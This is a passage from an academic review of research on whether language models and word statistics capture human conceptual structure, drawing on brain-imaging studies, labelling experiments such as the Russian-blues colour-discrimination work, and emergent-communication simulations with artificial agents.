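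Carota and colleagues instead compared the models' correlations directly. Their 23 participants silently read words for leg, arm and face actions, and for tools, animals and food. The experiential model used average ratings by 15 other people on 11 properties, such as colour, arm movement and pleasantness. The distributional model used GloVe, and a third model averaged the two models' dissimilarity matrices.

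The distributional model matched activity in three of the regions tested, the experiential model in seven and the combined model in nine. The experiential model did significantly better toward the back of the left inferior temporal gyrus. GloVe did better toward the front of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that some researchers think combines words into larger meanings. For object words, only the experiential and combined models matched activity in the left fusiform and angular gyri. For action words, both experiential and distributional information matched activity in frontal and temporal regions.

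These results favour a division of labour between the models over a single best model, but the number of regions each model matches is a poor guide to how much it explains. The experiential model separated the six word categories somewhat more clearly than GloVe did, so a region whose activity reflected only the categories would tend to match it better. The combined model may also have done well partly because averaging two imperfect measures of the same structure reduces noise. The experiential ratings are themselves averages of what people said about words, so the study compares two kinds of pooled data rather than text with anyone's private experience.

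Experience seems to matter even for technical vocabulary. *Indirect experiential grounding* found that abstract scientific concepts for which people listed similar properties also evoked similar activity in several brain areas, including visual and motor areas. About two-thirds of the tissue where this match was significant lay in areas that had responded in a separate visual task.

### What a caption preserves

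Text can also predict brain activity evoked by pictures. Bavaresco and colleagues analysed recordings of eight people looking at photographs without descriptions, including 906 photographs that all eight saw. They used captions and language models trained only on text to predict activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. Predicted and recorded activity correlated at roughly .3. Predictions from the best captions were only marginally worse than those from features of models that process the images.

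To find out why, the researchers varied both the captions and the language models. Human captions, about 11 words long, predicted activity least well. Machine-written captions of about 30 words, which contained more adjectives and words for visible things, predicted it best. With one language model, these captions raised the correlation from .34 to .37 in body regions and from .32 to .36 in place regions. Fluency may also help, since one set of machine captions did slightly better than the human ones despite being equally short.

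Models trained to represent the meaning of whole passages did better than models trained to predict the next word. The middle layers of the networks gave the best results. The same was true when the researchers compared captions with people's judgments of how similar the images were. Here the captions outperformed vision-only models.

This is good evidence that sentences can carry much of the structure in high-level visual regions, but weaker evidence that word statistics alone contain it. Whoever or whatever wrote the captions had seen the pictures, so visual information entered through the choice of words. The figures are also somewhat high because the researchers used the best-predicting layer for each voxel.

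### From a speaker's brain to a listener's

On the pooling account, speakers' representations influence each other in conversation. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, studied one direction of conversation, from speaker to listener. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record a Mandarin speaker retelling eight stories, and then 22 people listening to them. MEG measures the magnetic fields of active nerve cells and follows rapid changes better than fMRI.

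Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions, such as time, emotion and animacy (how strongly a word relates to living beings). The researchers estimated how the speaker's brain activity varied with these ratings, then used the estimated activity to predict the listeners' activity. The match was strongest when the listeners' activity lagged about a quarter of a second behind the speaker's, while there was almost no lag between two listeners.

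The language models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity as well as the human ratings did, but the patterns behind these predictions differed. Hong and colleagues compared how the ten dimensions related to each other across pairs of brain regions and found that larger models were generally closer to the human pattern. The biggest differences between models and people were in animacy, emotion and socialness, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones on emotion. The study used the models' ratings of isolated words, not their activations, and none of the five models is recent.

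Listeners' patterns of brain activity also predicted 34% to 38% of the variation in how well they understood the stories. This suggests that the alignment matters for understanding. But the analysis had only 21 listeners and 1,000 measurements of each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also used a single speaker, so it can't show which findings would hold for other speakers.

Shen and Koike (2026), in *How Representational Geometry Aligns Between Brains and Anchors to Semantics*, scanned both people during live communication. In each of 29 pairs, a sender looked at an image and described it in five sentences, using five given keywords. The receiver couldn't see the image and had to imagine it. The researchers built a matrix of dissimilarities between trials for each brain and recalculated it throughout the 15-second exchange.

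The receiver's structure gradually moved toward the sender's. It moved closer to that sender's structure than to those of senders in other pairs, so the shared task alone doesn't explain the effect. This is the most direct evidence here that talking brings two people's similarity structures together, at least for a few seconds.

Shen and Koike also compared brain activity in senders and receivers with BERT's vectors for the sender's descriptions. Over the exchange, both senders' and receivers' structures came to resemble those vectors, but the receivers' increase was not specific to their real partners. The vectors therefore seem to have captured something common to the descriptions without explaining the additional alignment between real partners. A better model than BERT might capture more of that alignment.

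### Word rate and position

Critics object that a language model may predict brain activity without capturing meaning. For example, a storyteller may speak faster in exciting passages. An fMRI scanner takes a reading about every two seconds, and language regions may respond more when more words fall within one reading. If researchers add up a model's vectors for those words, the total also reflects the number of words. The model could then predict brain activity from word rate alone.

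Position in the story can have a similar effect. Brain signals drift slowly during a scan, and a language model's activations also change gradually, because neighbouring words share most of their context. If researchers test the predictions on randomly chosen moments, each one is close in time to moments used for fitting. Anything that changes slowly could then predict the signal, including the time elapsed since the scan began.

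One precaution is to hold out whole stories for testing, as Hong and colleagues did, so that the test moments have no such neighbours. This doesn't remove effects that recur in every story, such as extra attention at the beginning. Another precaution is to include the simple features in the model and count only the improvement beyond them, as Hong and colleagues did for sound and pronunciation. They also replaced the real ratings with random numbers at the same moments, which preserved the timing of the words, and found that the real ratings predicted the listeners' activity better.

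That control is useful but not decisive, because the random numbers were spread evenly over each scale, whereas most words had real ratings close to the minimum on dimensions such as time and causality. The real ratings therefore marked the presence of a word more consistently, which could have improved their results even if meaning contributed nothing. Shuffling the real ratings among the words would have been a stricter test.

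Other designs avoid this objection. Carota and colleagues showed single words in a different random order in each run, at irregular intervals, and matched the categories for word length and frequency. Word rate and position in a story can't explain their results. Those factors also can't explain why captions predict brain activity in people who are only looking at photographs. The objection remains serious for experiments with continuous speech, which are the closest to ordinary language use.

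### Shared and idiosyncratic structure in text

A standard set of word vectors gives every participant the same similarity structure, so it can't explain why Ann's and Ben's brains differ. The matches in Carota and colleagues' study, and the receivers' match with BERT, are therefore evidence that text reflects the part of neural structure that people share.

Shared text may also help create the shared part of people's representations. Song, Li and colleagues found in *Reading experience reveals shared and idiosyncratic neural patterns* that people who had read more had brain activity more like that of other readers. This fits the view that language shapes minds, although similarities in education or attention among people who read a lot could also explain it.

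A text measure must use a person's own words to track what is idiosyncratic in their representations. In *Individual semantics in the human brain* (2017), 16 people listened to an eight-minute story in a scanner and listed words for what had come to mind during each segment of three to five seconds. The researchers compared the lists using latent semantic analysis, an older way of computing word vectors from a corpus. People whose lists were more similar also had more similar activity in the middle temporal gyri on both sides of the brain.

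Ordinary word statistics can therefore reflect some individual differences when each person supplies the words. But these lists recorded passing thoughts about one story. If two people's minds wandered at the same point, their words and brain activity could both have become more alike without any lasting similarity in how they organize concepts.

A stronger test would be to scan people twice and build a word model from each person's own writing, like Johns's Reddit models. Researchers could then check whether each model matches its writer's brain activity better than other people's in both sessions.

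## Experiments that change labels or communication

Even if a word model built from Ann's writing matched her brain activity better than anyone else's, that wouldn't show whether her thinking had shaped her language, her language had shaped her thinking, or her surroundings had shaped both. To find out, researchers have to change one thing and keep the others the same.

If language shapes representations, people who learn a new word for some objects should come to represent them differently from people who only see the objects. Researchers can test this by teaching people made-up words in an afternoon. The pooling account requires that representations shape language, so a change in how speakers represent things should change what they say. Researchers can't directly alter how people represent things, so they have mostly tested this with simulated agents, whose representations they can set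 and read.

### Geks and talps

Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, tested whether hearing names for shapes leads people to arrange the shapes in more similar ways. They drew two irregular blobs that were hard to name but easy to tell apart, then distorted each to make a family of similar shapes. They assigned 129 students to three groups.

Two of the groups first practised on 243 trials of a matching task. A shape appeared and vanished, and a second later the participant had to pick it out from two shapes, one from each family. One group heard a voice call each shape "a gek" or "a talp", depending on its family. The other group heard white noise of the same length. Participants didn't need the names to do the task, and both groups got 98% of the answers right. The third group had no practice.

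Everyone then did a spatial arrangement task with 20 shapes, ten from each family. The researchers computed the rank correlation between the distances in each person's arrangement and those in each other group member's arrangement. They averaged these correlations to get the person's alignment. The calculation does not use the family each shape belongs to.

They also calculated how strongly each arrangement separated the two families. Their score, categoricality, is the logarithm of the ratio of the average distance between families to the average distance within them.

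| | Names | White noise | No practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, first experiment | .20 | .12 | .11 |
| Categoricality, first experiment | .65 | .40 | .38 |
| Alignment, follow-up | .35 | .27 | .21 |
| Categoricality, follow-up | .66 | .60 | .49 |

In the first experiment, practice without names made almost no difference, but with names, alignment rose from .12 to .20. At a categoricality of .65, shapes from different families typically lay about 1.9 times as far apart as shapes from the same family, compared with 1.5 times at .40.

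The group that heard names also took longer on the matching task (692 milliseconds per trial, compared with 585), so its members may have studied the shapes more closely. In the follow-up, 122 people took part online, with dot patterns based on a circle and a square. The two practice groups now took almost exactly the same time, and the group that heard names was again the most aligned.

The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Each person's score depends on everyone else in the group, so the scores aren't independent. In a stricter test that accounts for this, the advantage of names over white noise was marginal in the first experiment and not significant in the follow-up. It was significant only when Suffill and colleagues combined the two experiments.

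### Representation or strategy

Suffill and colleagues conclude that names led people to represent the shapes more categorically. Differences in categoricality accounted for all of the effect of names on alignment in the first experiment and part of it in the follow-up. But someone who has heard about geks and talps might decide to put the geks on the left and the talps on the right without seeing the shapes any differently.

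Such a decision could easily produce the result. The 20 shapes have the same structure as the earlier example of ten animals and ten vehicles, where two people who agree only on the division into two kinds have an expected correlation of .75. If some participants sorted the shapes cleanly into two kinds and the others placed them at random, about one more participant in ten sorting cleanly would raise the average alignment from .12 to .20.

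Another analysis of the first experiment also points to strategy. When Suffill and colleagues looked only at distances within each family, the group that had heard names agreed less than the other two groups. They suggest that these participants may have relied on the categories and ignored the finer structure. This loss of detail did not recur in the follow-up, but the follow-up used the same sorting task, so it can't separate a change in representation from a change in strategy either. In an earlier experiment with pictures of mountains, names increased alignment only when participants had the goal of coordinating their categories, which is also consistent with a change in strategy.

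A task with right and wrong answers is a better test of whether labels change perception. In *Verbal Labels Reshape Perceptual Representations and Account for Linguistic Relativity*, Miller and Pulvermüller (2026) paired made-up words with patterns of vibration on the skin and measured how accurately people could tell the patterns apart. Accuracy improved when the words and patterns were paired consistently, but not when the pairings were inconsistent, when people practiced on the patterns alone, or when matched sequences of musical tones replaced the words.

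Deciding how to sort things can't help someone feel a difference between two vibrations, but participants may have compared the words the vibrations brought to mind. The conference abstract doesn't report the size of the improvement. Miller and Pulvermüller predict that such effects should shrink or disappear when people have to use their verbal memory for something else. The best-known test of that prediction used colours.

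### The dispute over Russian blues

Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at a time and asked which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. All three squares stayed on the screen, so the task required little memory. The task also had a correct answer, unlike earlier studies that asked people which colours go together. Steven Pinker had objected that people in those studies may have relied on the colour names because they had no other basis for choosing.

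In the experiment, Russian speakers responded faster when the two bottom squares had different Russian names than when they had the same name. For similar shades, this advantage was 124 milliseconds. English speakers had no such advantage at their own boundary between light and dark blue. Taniguchi and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that Russian speakers were faster than English speakers at telling the two blues apart, but the Russian speakers were slower overall, at 1,085 milliseconds compared with 938.

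Researchers cannot assign people a native language, and Russian and English speakers differ in more than their colour words. But the experiment did vary what participants held in memory while they compared colours. In some blocks they silently rehearsed a string of digits, and in others they remembered a spatial pattern. The Russian speakers' advantage was still 109 milliseconds with the spatial pattern, but with the digits it disappeared and even tended to reverse. Winawer and colleagues conclude that language is involved in the comparison as it happens.

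Russian speakers' accuracy without a second task fits less well. They chose correctly in 87% of trials with similar shades from different categories and 93% of those with similar shades from the same category, so they were faster but less accurate across the boundary. Haste is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the speed advantage remained with the spatial task and this loss of accuracy did not occur.

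Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with more trials for each pair of colours and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues. They did find one at the Russian boundary between light blue and green, so their method could detect such an effect. Russian speakers switched between the two words for blue more sharply than English speakers switched between "light blue" and "dark blue", but the boundary moved when the researchers showed more light or more dark shades.

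Martinovic and colleagues also offer another explanation for the 2007 result. Dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, and Winawer and colleagues averaged over light and dark pairs with only four trials per pair. If the Russian participants, who were slower in general, were especially slow on dark pairs within a category, they would seem to have an advantage across the boundary. This is a serious criticism of the comparison between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why rehearsing digits removed the advantage and remembering a pattern didn't. The first experiment by Martinovic and colleagues repeated only the condition without a second task and was not an exact replication. It was also small, with 17 Russian speakers, all bilingual since early childhood, and 18 controls, only 11 of whom had English as their first language.

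Brain recordings provide some evidence of an effect that doesn't depend on a deliberate choice. Greek also has separate words for light and dark blue. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Greek speakers' brains responded more strongly than English speakers' to an unexpected change between the two blues. Changes between shades of green produced similarly small responses in both groups. Other findings in this field have held up poorly. Several laboratories failed to replicate the claim that colour names matter more on the right side of the visual field, whose signals go to the left half of the brain, where most people process language.

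Words may also help people remember colours without changing what they see. In a common memory task, participants briefly see a colour and then have to pick it out from a pair. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, people do better when their own language has different names for the two colours. English speakers have this advantage at the boundary between green and blue, and speakers of Berinmo, which divides colours differently, have it at the boundaries in their language. The paper assesses a model in which people reconstruct the colour from an imprecise memory together with its category, so the name serves as a second record of the colour.

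If the 2007 result is real, it therefore favours a modest version of the view that language shapes minds, in which words help people as they compare things. People who silently name things while rating their similarity could still give ratings that resemble word statistics more closely than their perception does.

### Talking about tangrams

The participants in these experiments learned or used words alone. In *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues (2025) instead studied pairs of people who had to find their own words for 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces and have no established names. One partner described six of the figures in a certain order, and the other, in a separate room, had to pick them out in that order. The pairs did this 24 times, taking turns, and then agreed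 on a single word for each figure.

Before and after talking with a partner, each participant rated the similarity of all 66 pairs of figures. The researchers compared real partners with "pseudo-pairs" (two participants who had each talked to someone else).

| Correlation between two people's ratings | Real partners | Pseudo-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before talking | .43 | .40 |
| After talking | .35 | .28 |

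After talking, real partners agreed more than pseudo-pairs did, though the difference was only just significant. In both groups, agreement was lower than before talking, likely because each pair developed its own way of seeing the figures. This would have moved everyone away from the obvious similarities in shape, but moved partners in a similar direction.

Partners also took similar amounts of time to confirm that a word matched a figure. Their reaction times to the tangrams correlated at .28, compared with .10 for pseudo-pairs. Drawings of common objects showed no such difference. This is weaker evidence of shared representations than it seems, because partners heard the same words for the tangrams, while members of pseudo-pairs heard different ones. The researchers corrected for the length of the words and how similar they were to each other, but other differences between the words could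 also have affected reaction times.

Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and only 17 pairs provided ratings. Partners also gave their second ratings after agreeing on the words, so the effect could come from sharing labels rather than from the conversation. If the effect holds up, it could both help and hinder pooling, because conversation can make two people more alike while making them less like people they haven't talked to. A community would converge only if its members changed partners often enough for local habits to spread.

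### Simulated learners with and without names

In *The role of shared labels and shared experiences in representational alignment*, Mukherjee, Suresh and colleagues (2024) used neural networks because they could choose every picture the networks saw, while human participants bring a lifetime of experience that researchers can't control. The networks first learned from ordinary photographs without labels, then trained on 120 images of spheres, cubes, cylinders and capsules in various sizes, colours and orientations. Two networks could share 0%, 33%, 50% or 100% of these training images.

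Some networks learned to name the shape in each picture. Others learned only to pick a picture's identical copy over a picture of a different kind of shape. A third set learned both tasks. The researchers then compared the networks' activations for 480 new images, using the negative logarithm of the Procrustes misfit as the alignment score.

Networks that learned only names had an average alignment of 3.05, those that did both tasks 2.58, and those that only matched pictures 1.67. If these scores use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical misfits of about 5%, 8% and 19%. Networks that shared more training images were more aligned, but sharing images mattered much less for networks that had learned names. Learning names made two networks more alike even when they had trained on the same images.

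The experiment is good evidence that shared labels can make up for a lack of shared experience, at least for networks, which fits the view that language shapes minds. But the result depends on the training. Mukherjee and colleagues chose the four correct names and rewarded the networks for separating exactly those four kinds of shape, much as Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned the same five colour words. The networks never talked to each other and did not help create the language.

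Tomasello and colleagues ran a similar intervention on a network designed to imitate 12 regions of the human brain. They trained 16 such networks on two shades of blue and two of green without names, then made two copies of each network. The "Russian" copy learned a different word for each blue, and the "English" copy learned one word for both. Both copies learned a single word for the greens. RSA then showed that the two blues produced distinct activity in the Russian copies and similar activity in the English ones.

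Since the copies had identical histories, the words must have caused the difference. However, the network's learning rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together, so a colour's circuit grows to include the cells for its word. Giving two colours different words adds different cells to their circuits, whereas a shared word adds the same cells to both. The simulation therefore shows how names could change a representation, but this result was to be expected in a network with this learning rule.

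### Topographic similarity

In other simulations, agents invent their own language. Researchers usually start with a referential game, in which a speaker sees a target and sends a message, and a listener has to pick the target from among other items. Both get a reward if the listener is right. The messages mean nothing at first, and the agents learn to use them by trial and error.

Researchers often compute the resulting language's topographic similarity to find out whether it reflects the structure of what it describes. This is the rank correlation, across pairs of meanings, between how far apart the meanings are and how far apart their messages are. The invented example below has four objects and two possible languages.

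| Object | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | ka | ka |
| red square | ko | mo |
| blue circle | ma | ko |
| blue square | mo | ma |

The distance between two objects is the number of properties in which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters in which they differ. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these distances over all six pairs of objects. In language A, the first letter stands for colour and the second for shape, so the two distances are equal for every pair and the topographic similarity is 1. Language B assigns the same four messages to the objects differently. The red circle and the red square differ in one property, but their messages, *ka* and *mo*, differ in both letters. The topographic similarity of language B is −.5.

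Listeners can identify every object equally well in both languages, so successful communication doesn't require high topographic similarity. Human vocabularies are more like language B in this respect, since *dog* is closer in spelling to *fog* than to *wolf*. Text models recover similarity structure from the contexts in which people use words, and topographic similarity ignores those contexts. A low score therefore wouldn't be evidence against pooling. The measure is more informative about messages with several parts, because it can show whether agents construct similar messages for similar things.

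### Agents that agree with each other but not with what they see

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) examined the agents' internal representations rather than only their messages. They showed a sender and a receiver the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knew which one was the target and sent one of 100 symbols. The agents received the output of a network already trained to recognize objects, rather than raw pixels, so their input contained a good deal of information about what was in the photographs.

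The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents from different random starting points and used RSA to compare the sender, the receiver and their input. They expected the two agents to become more similar to each other and to the input. In the 96 pairs that learned to communicate, the agents' similarity structures correlated with each other at .98, but each agent's correlated with the input at only .33. In the four pairs that failed, the senders stayed closer to the input, with a correlation of .58.

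Pictures of the same kind of thing became less similar. Two photographs of avocados, for example, had a similarity of .82 in the input and −.27 for the sender. This is surprising because the agents never had to tell one avocado from another, so they might have been expected to treat all avocados alike. Some pictures of different things became more similar, such as a cabin in a field and a telephone, which went from .02 to .94.

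Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents pairs of images made of random noise. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so their code evidently didn't depend on what the pictures showed. A code such as "the target is the brighter one" would work for almost any two images without conveying any information about the objects in them.

In a harder version of the game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two things, so that they couldn't rely on details of a particular picture. Only 19 of the 100 pairs learned to communicate. Their representations correlated at .90 with each other and at about .4 with the input. The best pair still succeeded on 87% of the noise images.

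A language could mirror its speakers' representations even if those representations had lost the structure of the world, and the alignment of .98 is consistent with this. But if the symbols only indicate how one image compares with another, they don't stand for either image, and no one could use the messages to recover the agents' similarity structure. Bouchacourt and Baroni think the agents did use such relative comparisons, because in more than 99% of noise pairs the sender chose a different symbol when the target changed. This isn't decisive, since a sender with a separate symbol for each image would also change symbols.

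Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with a newer vision network and multi-symbol messages. As the agents learned, their representations became more similar to each other and less similar to the input. The drift also affects topographic similarity, a common measure of whether an emergent language combines parts into larger meanings as human languages do. Across runs, this measure correlated at .838 with the alignment between the two agents.

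Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that structured messages make it easier for the listener to adjust to the speaker. If so, topographic similarity is partly an indirect measure of how far two agents have adapted to each other. A researcher who changes the game and sees topographic similarity rise might conclude that the language has become more human-like, even if the only change is that the agents are more closely aligned. Reporting the alignment between agents alongside topographic similarity would reveal this.

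They also tried to prevent the drift by penalizing the agents when their similarity structures diverged from each other or from the input. With this penalty, the agents kept the structure of the input and communicated just as well, and topographic similarity rose. But they did no better on pairs of pictures that require attention to how things are related, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree, and they still performed above chance on noise. The penalty also required access to both agents' internal states, which no community of speakers has.

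### Agents that have to explain what they see

Agents can even agree on words without representing anything. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the minimal naming game, in which each agent has only a list of words for one object. A speaker picks a word from its list. If the listener also has that word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. After enough meetings between random pairs, the whole population uses the same word, regardless of what the object looks like.

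In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, by contrast, the listener weighs each word against its own representation, and neither agent gets a reward for being understood. Each agent also has to model its own observations, which pushes it to preserve their structure regardless of its partner. Two agents that treated an avocado as unlike other avocados would explain their observations badly, however well they understood each other. The need to model observations is probably why these agents sort images sensibly, but no experiment described here tests this by removing only that requirement.

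Nomura and colleagues provide the closest comparison. Two simulated agents had to draw a curve together, but each could see only part of the scene. Each agent learned to predict how its view would change and exchanged messages with the other. When choosing how to act, it used either its own message or its partner's, whichever better explained what it had recently seen. When the agents' perceptual abilities differed, pairs that exchanged messages coordinated better than pairs that didn't. A centralized system did better still, but the agents' messages reflected the state of the scene more accurately when neither agent had direct access to the other's internal state.

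That result supports one part of the pooling account by showing that agents with different partial views can build messages that reflect more of the world than either agent sees. But there were only two agents, and they exchanged lists of numbers rather than sentences. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) extends the naming game to emotion, where each agent's representation depends on its own bodily sensations, so speakers would contribute more of the structure themselves.

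The pooling account also predicts that agents with different representations will develop different languages. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) tests this by changing how agents process images and relating the changes to the languages they develop. As its title indicates, language and perception influence each other. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents show that this influence doesn't guarantee a language that reflects the world, since two agents can succeed by adapting to each other. People are more like the agents in the Metropolis–Hastings game, because they have to recognize food, faces and danger whether or not anyone is talking about them.
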